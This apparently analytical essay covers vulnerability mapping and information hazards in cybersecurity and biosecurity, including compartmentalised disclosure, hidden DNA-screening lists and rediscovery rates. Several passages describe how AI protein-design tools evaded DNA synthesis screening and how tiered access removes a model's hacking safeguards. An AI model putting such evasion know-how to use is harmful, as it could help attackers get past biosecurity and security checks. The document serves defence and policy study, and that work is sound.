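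### When one group can decide for everyone

The company could decide for itself whether to run the exercise and what to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such decisions tend to go wrong even if everyone means well. If each of several groups can act alone, the action goes ahead even if only one group favours it. The most optimistic group therefore decides for all of them, and it is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger.

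Suppose that mapping some area of biology would do more harm than good, and that each group able to do it has an 80 per cent chance of realising this. If there is only one such group, there is a 20 per cent chance that it goes ahead by mistake. If there are five and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten equally careful groups, it is 89 per cent.

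If the five groups voted and all followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would be only about 6 per cent. Giving each group a veto would be a poor solution, because a single mistaken objection could then block mapping that was a good idea. If each group had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance of a block would be 67 per cent. Real groups read the same papers and make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them raises the risk by less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

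The curse gives a careful group reason to hold back if others with similar evidence have done so. It doesn't stop a group that ignores the argument, and as AI gets cheaper, more groups will be able to search. Esvelt thought in 2021 that restraint by the United States and its allies would probably be enough for at least some years, because the United States was the largest funder of virus prediction. But he has also told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he sees few plausible futures in which people never learn to build agents that could bring down today's civilisation. If he is right, leaving an area unsearched only gives defenders more time, which they have to use to build defences.

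### Defences that need no list of attacks

Nielsen recommends general defences and compares them to fire safety. Builders use fire-resistant materials and governments require alarms and exits, but nobody tries to invent a match that can't burn down a house. General protections such as sprinklers work however a fire starts.

Memory-safe programming languages are a similar defence for software. Many serious flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Before a program runs, languages such as Rust automatically reject most code that could do this. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory flaws had fallen from 76 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its Android operating system in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without first finding every flaw in the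 old code.

Machine-checked proofs can rule out more flaws than tests can, because a test tries a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every input within its terms, including ones that no attacker has thought of yet. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

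Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about a library for RISC-V chips. They guarantee that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but they don't cover longer inputs or other kinds of failure. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before it could complete a proof, so even building this defence uncovers specific weaknesses.

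Engineers segment networks on the assumption that attackers will sometimes get in. An electricity company might separate its office computers from the machines that control the supply, and allow only a few kinds of message between them. An attacker who breaks into an office computer must then get past another barrier to reach those machines, whichever flaw they used to break in.

Defences against disease can also work without being tailored to a particular threat. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or disable airborne viruses that nobody has identified. Esvelt wants to give essential workers comfortable respirators at least as protective as the powered ones that cost $1,000. He thinks these could keep food, water, electricity and hospitals going through a pandemic that killed 30 per cent of the people it infected.

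He also proposes reading the genetic material in wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry. Laboratories would look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common, without needing to know what it comes from. A sequence that doubles every four days becomes about 1,000 times as common in 40 days, so it should eventually stand out if the samples are large enough.

### Choosing and paying for general defences

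People who favour mapping can reply that nobody can choose sensibly among these defences without knowing something about the attacks. Each of them leaves gaps:

| Defence | Examples of what it does not stop |
|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Stolen passwords and errors in a program's logic |
| Machine-checked proofs | Any failure outside the proved property |
| Network segmentation | Damage within the part that the attacker has entered |
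| Clean indoor air | Infection through food, water or insects |
| Respirators | Infection of people who don't have or wear them |
| Early detection | Infection itself, unless someone acts on the warning |

A government with a limited budget has to decide which gaps matter most, which depends partly on which attacks are feasible. Google knew that memory flaws were worth worrying about because people had spent decades finding them. People who wrote fire codes could learn from buildings that had burned down, but nobody wants to wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how to defend against one.

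This is a good reply, but defenders may need only coarse knowledge. Everyone knows that some diseases spread through the air, and that is enough to justify filters. Defenders may often be able to choose a defence by knowing which classes of attack are likely, without knowing a single working example. The hard case is an attack that gets round every general defence, because defenders might not discover the gap unless they looked for that attack.

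General defences are also expensive. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. At that rate, it would spend the Global Virome Project's ten-year budget in about a day and a half. Looking for dangers is cheaper, which may be one reason people are keener to do it. Esvelt's testimony puts the cost of monitoring waste water at "a few hundred billion dollars per year". That would be around a billion dollars for each port, so "billion" is probably a slip for "million".

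Nielsen accepts that protecting the outside world has historically been far slower and more expensive than making a product safe, and that companies have much less incentive to do it. Google's progress took five years and concerned one operating system. AI can speed up the writing of proofs, but people would still have to install better ventilation in millions of buildings. If a hostile AI could arrive within a few years, defenders might do better to find and repair the worst weaknesses first, if those can be repaired. Otherwise, they could start with general defences such as ventilation.

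## The case for searching under compartments

Defenders who look for the worst weaknesses don't have to show the whole list to everyone who helps with the repairs. A building inspector, for example, can tell each tenant only about their own door. People who favour compartmentalising a mapping effort in this way hope to get most of the repairs that a wide search makes possible, while leaving much less information for thieves to steal.

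### Splitting up the map

The simplest technique is to divide the findings by job. Suppose 100 people work on a map of 1,000 weaknesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they know in a given year. If everyone can read the whole map, the chance that it leaks within the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they work in 20 teams of five, and each team can read only its own 50 weaknesses, each team has about a 5 per cent chance of a leak. The expected number of weaknesses leaked in a year falls from about 634 to about 49.

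But the chance that something leaks is still 63 per cent. If any one of the weaknesses would let an attacker kill millions of people, making leaks smaller helps little. Compartments help more if only a few weaknesses are that dangerous, because one small team can then look after those.

Ranking the weaknesses is hard to divide among teams, because somebody has to compare them all to decide which to repair first. Each team could give a coordinator only a code number, an estimate of the damage and the cost of repair. The coordinator would then learn that item 412 was urgent without learning what it was. But every team would have a reason to exaggerate the severity of its own items, and the coordinator would struggle to detect it.

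Defenders can also separate the people who find weaknesses from the people who fix them. A finder may have to write a working attack to prove that a software flaw is real, but the programmer who repairs it usually needs to know only where the flaw is and what goes wrong. The finder can keep the attack, try it on the repaired program and then delete it. The repair team then doesn't receive the working attack, which is what unskilled attackers would most want. However, a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to fix it can often work out how to exploit it.

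Far more people may have to install a repair than write it, and defenders can send them the fix without the reason for it. If one lock on the third floor is faulty, the inspector can have the locksmith replace all 20 locks on that floor. A burglar who watches learns only that something was wrong on the third floor, but the owner pays for 19 locks he didn't need. Software makers can similarly hide an important repair in a routine update, although attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Hiding the reason is much harder when the fix is expensive, because people who are told to shut a power station for a month will ask why.

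Some outsiders need to know more, such as researchers who want to check the findings or build on them. Defenders can sort findings into tiers by how dangerous they are and vet people more strictly for the higher tiers. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for the tools as well as the results. They argue that controlling access makes misuse less likely and lets overseers see how people use a tool.

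Finally, each finding should have a date on which someone decides whether to publish it, destroy it or keep it secret for longer. Without a date, officials will tend to keep everything secret, because they are more likely to get into trouble for releasing a finding than for withholding it. Destroying a finding is most useful when the search that produced it would be hard to repeat, and achieves little if an AI can repeat the search for a few hundred dollars.

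### What the adversary already knows

Compartments are a burden, so defenders have to decide which findings need them. Lewis and colleagues suggest comparing a finding with what is already widely available, since it is highly hazardous only if it adds a lot to an adversary's ability to do harm. They also advise considering how the hazard will change, since a finding that only a rich laboratory could use today may be dangerous once the technique gets cheap. Defenders who can't tell how dangerous a finding is should usually be cautious, because underestimating the hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

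The size of the worst outcome matters too. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues compare this case with that of the botulinum toxin whose discoverers withheld its sequence. The worst likely result of publishing that sequence was a terrorist attack, so the benefits of at least limited sharing may have outweighed the risk. A smallpox virus that resisted vaccines could threaten civilisation, so publishing the mousepox result needed a much stronger justification.

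Lewis and colleagues want researchers to make these judgements before they start work, because a public argument about suppressing a result draws attention to it. In September 2011, a Dutch virologist told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among laboratory mammals. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing the work, but the main result was already public.

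That case was also difficult because secrecy would keep the results from health workers who monitor bird flu, who could have used them to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Full publication would help a terrorist, so Lewis and colleagues favour looking for options in between, such as checking who gets access to the information.

### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft tried such an option after it found a weakness in the checks on synthetic DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which use software to screen orders for genes that would produce toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could alter a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewriting a sentence in different words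 while keeping the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea with two large DNA suppliers, and the altered versions passed the screening.

They had done the work for an AI safety workshop. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council turned up holding their paper and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

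The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Telling these experts meets Lewis and colleagues' test, because they would gain little from hearing about the weakness and could do a lot to repair it.

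Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that the group worked on repairs in confidence for ten months and waited until screening companies had widely adopted them before publishing in *Science* in October 2025.

By then the researchers had generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the repair, the software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reported that one program caught only about 23 per cent of the altered toxins, and that upgrades raised the average across programs to 72 per cent. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the improvement, because the first is for a single program and the second is an average. The 72 per cent also seems to include many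 designs that probably wouldn't work. The upgraded programs caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs, and a later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, puts the rate after the repair at 97 per cent.

A miss rate of 3 per cent is low enough to seriously hinder an attacker. If the misses were random, the attacker would set off about 32 alarms for every design that got through. But better software makes no difference at suppliers that don't screen their orders, and Ticong notes that some still don't.

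It is also unclear how dangerous the weakness was. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered toxins would have been poisonous. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the suppliers, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), cites laboratory tests on harmless proteins, which suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. The paper concludes that the repairs hold up against widely used design tools, but that much better tools would defeat them and no replacement is ready to use.

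Publishing the result was almost as difficult as repairing the weakness. Microsoft had more or less intended the first version to be too vague for other scientists to reproduce, and *Science* rejected it for that reason. The two sides eventually agreed to leave the dangerous data and code out of the paper and have a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), look after them. Scientists who want to see this material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes keeping the material confidential. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. It can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

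The Paraphrase Project is good evidence that compartments can work, but it was a fairly easy case. A few companies make the screening software, and they could repair it within months. If Microsoft had found a weakness in water treatment instead, it might have had to tell thousands of water companies, and some would have needed years to rebuild their plants.

Even in DNA screening, the group that needs to know can be large. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one screening program often affects others too, which is less common with ordinary software flaws. Anyone who finds such a weakness therefore has to tell several competing companies at once, and a single leak could expose them all. A consortium of companies and researchers has written data-sharing agreements for this purpose and is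 setting up a permanent group to coordinate the work.

### Proving and checking things in secret

IBBIS decides whom to trust with a secret. Cryptography can sometimes let people prove or check something without trusting anyone with it.

Suppose the building inspector finds in March that door 217 is unlocked, and wants to be able to prove later that she knew. She can make a hash commitment using a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the string or find two texts that produce the same one. She writes "Door 217 is unlocked", adds a long random number, runs both through the function and publishes only the string. In June, after the locksmith has finished, she publishes the sentence and the random number. Anyone can run them through the same function and see that the string matches, so she can't pretend she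 meant door 305.

The random number is needed because the building has only 400 doors. Without it, a burglar could compute the string for "Door 1 is unlocked", then for door 2, and so on until one matched the published string. An inspector could cheat by publishing a commitment for every door and later revealing only those that turned out to be right. Readers should therefore count a finder's commitments and ask what happened to the ones she never revealed.

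A commitment doesn't show that the finder is right until she reveals its contents. If she wants to convince people before the repair, she needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose a corridor forms a loop, with two entrances side by side and a locked door at the far end. An inspector tells the owner that she can get through the door, but won't say how. She goes in by either entrance while he looks away. He then calls out one of the entrances at random, and she has to come out of that one. If she can't open the door, she has a 1 in 2 chance each round of already being on the correct side. She would pass 20 rounds by luck only about once in a million attempts, so the owner will soon believe her without learning how she does it.

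The finder of a software flaw can prove in a similar way that she knows an input that makes the program misbehave. Researchers have done this for real programs, though the proof takes far more computing than the attack. Both sides have to agree in advance on an exact definition of misbehaviour, which is possible for a memory error. There is no such definition for "this virus would cause a pandemic", so zero-knowledge proofs are much less useful in biology. Everyone who sees the proof also learns that the program has a flaw, which is an attention hazard.

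DNA suppliers need to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but a readable list would help attackers, and customers don't want strangers to read their orders. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that Esvelt helped to set up, runs a screening system that keeps both the list and the orders private. It breaks each order into short stretches and looks for exact matches on the hidden list.

Small numbers can show how this works. Suppose that an order is just a number, that the only dangerous order is 4, and that after every calculation everyone keeps only the remainder from dividing by 23. The keeper of the list has a secret number, 3. He works out 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and puts 18 on the list in place of 4. A supplier then wants to check an order that happens to be 4:

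1. The supplier picks its own secret number, 2, and sends the keeper 4² = 16.
2. The keeper applies his secret number to get 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 2, and sends that back.
3. The supplier removes the effect of its own secret number by raising the answer to the sixth power, which reverses squaring in this system. It gets 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18.

The supplier finds 18 on the list and stops the order. If the order had been 9, the supplier would have got 16, which is not on the list. The keeper saw only 16 in the first step, and he would have seen the same number if the order had been 9 and the supplier's secret number had been 3. A real system uses enormous numbers, so nobody can do the equivalent of working back from 18 to 4. SecureDNA also divides the keeper's secret number among several servers, so a thief who breaks into one of them can't use it to test guesses.

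A hidden list is the neatest way to release a fix without revealing the reason for it. If a mapping effort found a new biological danger, its staff could add an entry, and suppliers would start blocking matching orders without learning what the danger was. But anyone who can submit an order can find out whether that order is on the list, so the operators still need to know who is asking and limit how often they can ask.

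### Access to AI that can hack

AI companies also use tiers, but mostly to restrict access to the tool that does the searching rather than to the findings. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic added 150 more in June 2026, including companies in power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme.

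In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers for people who want to use its strongest models for security work with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
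| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The tiers strongly affect what the models will do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

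The middle tier is therefore the main concern. If 100 organisations filled all their places in it, 7,500 people could use a model that, on this test, effectively has no safeguards. Anthropic requires these organisations to carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. But the organisations only have to attest that they do these things, and a thief needs to get past only the organisation with the weakest security.

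Anthropic also generally keeps records of what people in the programme do, so that it can detect misuse. Those records presumably describe many unrepaired flaws, which would make them worth stealing. Some customers can get an exemption, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on systems they control.

Of the programme's rules, those for security firms that work for clients come closest to dividing information by need to know. A firm's staff can use Claude to look for flaws, but the client never instructs the model or sees its raw output. The client receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed.

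### What compartments cost

Teams that can't see each other's findings repeat each other's work. If two teams search independently for the same 100 flaws and each finds 50, they can expect 25 of their findings to overlap. Together they would then have found 75 different flaws with the effort of finding 100.

Defenders who search under compartments may also miss attacks that combine several weaknesses. Suppose one team knows that an office block's electronic locks open in a power cut, and another knows that anyone can reach the fuse box. Each team might file its finding as a minor fault. A later AI that looks at the whole building would see that it could open every door by cutting the power at the fuse box. Defenders could let one trusted AI read everything and look for combinations, but that would recreate the complete map in one place.

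Compartments also leave out people who could help. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June already had systems to protect in April. Most of the laboratories that could have corrected the botulinum mistake were also left out. The people who decide who gets access don't know in advance who will spot an error, so they will sometimes exclude someone who would have.

Outsiders can't easily check the finder's claims, either. The security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had reported a great many flaws, almost none of them patched, while refusing to release the details. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called the company's "trust us" attitude a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if people think they are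 unusually powerful, so Schneier was right to want evidence. But without the details, he couldn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

Anthropic presumably withheld the details so that attackers couldn't use them before patches were ready, which is the usual practice in software and one Microsoft also followed. If almost none of the flaws had patches, this was a good reason to withhold them. Schneier's complaint about slow repairs therefore weakens his complaint about secrecy.

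That autumn, outsiders could still see only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic reported. The Hacker News reports that, by Anthropic's count, Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. In late September, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck counted 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. That is about one for every 430 that Anthropic reported, although many repaired flaws may never get a public entry.

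Anthropic could narrow this gap without publishing dangerous details. An independent auditor could check 50 findings chosen at random. If all 50 were genuine, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of the whole list was genuine, and the auditor would have seen only 50 of the findings. Hash commitments could also help, because a finder who publishes one for every flaw can't later invent flaws or quietly drop embarrassing ones.

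The hardest drawback of compartments to reduce is the power they give to whoever runs them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a "new power center" in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid this way depends on both. Either might have commercial or political reasons to refuse, and an outsider would find it hard to tell these from genuine worries about security. Microsoft gave up some of this power over the Paraphrase data by having IBBIS handle the requests. It also funded the programme with an endowment, so IBBIS doesn't have to ask it for more money each year.

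## Would attackers or a later AI find the same weaknesses anyway?

People who want to search first and people who want to leave some areas unsearched disagree mainly about what would happen if defenders didn't search. Suppose defenders need a year to repair a weakness, and there is a 5 per cent chance that their findings leak before they finish. If attackers had a 50 per cent chance of finding the weakness on their own over the next decade, the search removes a large risk and adds a small one. If attackers had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the search makes an attack about 50 times as likely. Compartmentalizing the findings can lower the 5 per cent chance of a leak, but whether it is worth the trouble also depends on how likely attackers were to find the weakness on their own.

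Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a weakness that someone else has already found. They have measured it mostly in software, where people report flaws to the maker, who can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

### Whether finding software flaws pays

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that finding and publishing software flaws might not be worth the effort. When a company releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users take months to install the fix. Rescorla uses C_pub for the damage from the attacks that follow the release. If an attacker finds the flaw first, he can also exploit it secretly until somebody notices and the company releases a fix, which causes further damage, C_priv.

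A researcher who reports a flaw therefore causes the cost C_pub for certain. If she keeps quiet, the cost is C_priv + C_pub, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has some probability p. Reporting it reduces the expected cost only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be above 80 per cent.

Rescorla estimated p by checking whether years of work had used up the supply of flaws. If people will find 60 flaws in a program during its life, any particular flaw has a 60 per cent chance of being found if the program has 100 flaws, but only a 0.06 per cent chance if it has 100,000. He looked at a public database of flaws found between 1997 and 2002, and saw little sign that programs were running out of them. On the most favourable reading, people took about two and a half years to find half of a program's flaws. But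 he couldn't rule out that the supply was effectively endless, in which case p would be close to zero.

Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, Rescorla thought most people would rather suffer the attacks later than now. If people discount future harm by 3 per cent a year, an attacker's discovery has to cause about 12 per cent more harm than a researcher's for reporting flaws to be worthwhile. He doubted that the difference was that large, because attackers who use a secret flaw heavily tend to get noticed. He cited a claim that such flaws stay secret for about a month on average.

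The same formula gives a very different answer for catastrophes. Ordinary criminals want to use a flaw again and again, which limits how much they can do before someone notices. An attacker who wants to black out a country may need to use it only once, so C_priv could be far larger than C_pub. If it is 99 times as large, p has to be only 1 per cent. Rescorla also wrote that the result might be different if companies could fix flaws without revealing them, and that automatic discovery of flaws, which defenders now use AI for, might well be worthwhile.

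Ozment replied a year later in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with evidence that p was not close to zero. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes thank more than one person for reporting a flaw. For bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Ozment used the finders' own reports and emails to check whether they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders.

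The 7.7 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw before Microsoft fixed it, which usually took less than three months. Microsoft may also have failed to credit some of them. Even so, the figure is far below 80 per cent. Ozment showed that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but not that it was common enough to justify looking for ordinary flaws.

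Ozment's explanation of why rediscovery happens has held up better than the number. Rescorla had assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. Ozment pointed out that people use similar tools, concentrate on the same security-critical parts of a program, and look for more flaws of the same kind when someone publicises a new one. For example, researchers published 22 different flaws in image-processing software between August and October 2004. One flaw can therefore be almost certain to be found again within weeks while another in the same program stays hidden for decades.

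Ozment also found signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws in an old version of OpenBSD was shrinking as people found them. A later study with more data confirmed the decline, but found that it began later and was slower than he had thought.

### Two measurements from 2017

Until 2017, researchers had little data on flaws that attackers kept to themselves. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, analysed details of more than 200 exploits obtained from a private group. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-days, flaws with no public fix. The report estimated that, after a year, other people had found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and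 a half years.

In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often separate people had reported the same flaw to the makers of four well-known programs. They looked mainly at flaws that the makers rated as high or critical:

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
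| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Like Ozment, they could see rediscoveries only until the maker released a fix, and some records were incomplete. The table omits the best-known case, Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that exposed a large part of the web. Two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, after it had been there for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

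The two studies' results differ partly because Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in a private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw. People who build exploits choose flaws that are useful for breaking into things, and presumably prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. People who report flaws to a company also send in ones that are easy to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws reported through its programmes had duplicates, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next tier down.

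The samples were also very different. Ablon and Bogart had reliable dates for only 127 exploits, and most of the exploits in their collection targeted software whose code is secret, chiefly Microsoft's. Anyone can read the code of the four programs in the table, which probably makes rediscovery easier.

Neither study could count flaws that two attackers had each found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about the RAND figures, since critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival spies, who don't publish what they find.

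For a mapping effort, the RAND figure is probably the better guide to what human attackers would have found, because the effort would also be looking for flaws that others had missed. At that rate, if defenders found 100 serious flaws and did nothing about them, other people would disclose about six within a year. This is much closer to Rescorla's view than to the assumption that attackers will soon find everything. But people found all the flaws in these studies, with some help from automated testing tools.

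### When the searchers are AI models

Ozment's first reason for rediscovery was that people use similar tools, and anyone can rent similar AI models. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how often cheap models would find flaws that a more elaborate AI system had found first. They work for AISLE, whose system has discovered more than 280 flaws in public software. They chose 95 of these from eight projects, including OpenSSL and the file-transfer tool curl, which people had been checking for years.

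They gave the unrepaired code to ten models, five of them open-weight and five of them small, inexpensive models from large companies. Each model examined the code for every flaw four times, with several rounds of review to discard weak reports. A stronger model then graded the reports without information about which model had written them. It gave credit only if a report identified the same piece of code, mistake, method of attack and consequence.

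The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws (68 per cent) in four runs costing $128, and six of the ten models found at least 50. Running a model four times instead of once added between 12 and 20 flaws. Mixing models helped more than repetition, with twelve runs split among three cheaper models finding 70 flaws for $66. All the runs together found 85.

An attacker can repeat a search with several poor models that make different mistakes, rather than one as good as the model that did it first. People may also miss a flaw for decades, as they did with the one in OpenBSD, and the next AI may then find it easily. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that, without a model like Mythos, researchers could already find many of the flaws it finds.

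The result varied widely by programming language. A typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws written in JavaScript and 63 per cent of those in PHP, two languages common on websites, but only 31 per cent of those in C. Even when the models first received a short briefing on the code, all ten missed the same eleven flaws, nine of which were in C. This is reassuring for defenders, because much of the internet's basic software is written in C.

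The models also had a large advantage over a real attacker. Simecek and colleagues told them which files to examine, usually about 900 lines of code in all, while an attacker would have to search the whole project. Four runs at the best model's prices cost about $1.35 per flaw, so examining 1,000 groups of files of that size would cost about $1,350, which is not much of an obstacle. Sorting the results would be harder. The models produced about 2.2 different reports for each group, so the attacker might have to check 2,200 reports, most of them useless.

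Because the models were told where to look, the experiment is also a good test of an attention hazard. If a list leaked that named the files with serious flaws but didn't describe the flaws, these figures suggest that someone with a cheap model could work out as many as two-thirds of them. Defenders who split up their findings should therefore treat a flaw's location as almost as sensitive as its description, at least for software whose code anyone can read.

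The 68 per cent figure may be too high as a general estimate. The sample contains only flaws that an AI had already found, so it leaves out those that AI is bad at finding. The flaws were public by the time of the test, and some of the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. AISLE also sells systems that find flaws. But the test used small models and a simple search, and an attacker could use better versions of both.

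Anthropic has changed its own disclosure rules because of rediscovery. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published in November, shortens the time a software maker has to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. From January 2027, this window falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. Anthropic says that the old window was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and that it is now seeing more rediscovery as models improve.

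The 2017 figures would hardly have justified this change. Herr and colleagues found that other people had reported 6.9 per cent of Chrome's flaws within a month of the first report and 9.5 per cent within three months. For Android, the shares were 13.9 and 20.2 per cent. Shortening the window from three months to one would have avoided rediscovery for only about 3 per cent of Chrome's flaws and 6 per cent of Android's.

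Anthropic doesn't publish its new rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the rate has changed. It accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on software maintainers, many of whom already have more reports than they can handle, so it presumably thinks the rate has risen a lot. It will still negotiate longer deadlines for flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. Rediscovery of those flaws would also do the most damage.

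### How long a lead lasts

A mapping AI that is much better than any other will find some flaws that no attacker's model can find yet. How long that lasts depends on how quickly other models catch up. Open-weight models matter most because their makers can't monitor users or withdraw the models after release.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of leading models. AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.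 For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also matched the model's hacking skills to those of Opus 4.6. But on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump, and AISI warned that its own estimate didn't predict how long open-weight models would take to make the same jump.

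Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at writing exploits. By then, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported.

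If that test is a fair guide, the lead that Anthropic's partners gained in April at finding flaws had mostly gone within five months. Their lead at exploiting flaws lasted longer. Defenders get extra time because a developer can use its own model before releasing it, and attackers need time to run a search after they get one. A reasonable guess is that a software flaw that only the best AI can find today will be within reach of many other people in six months to a year.

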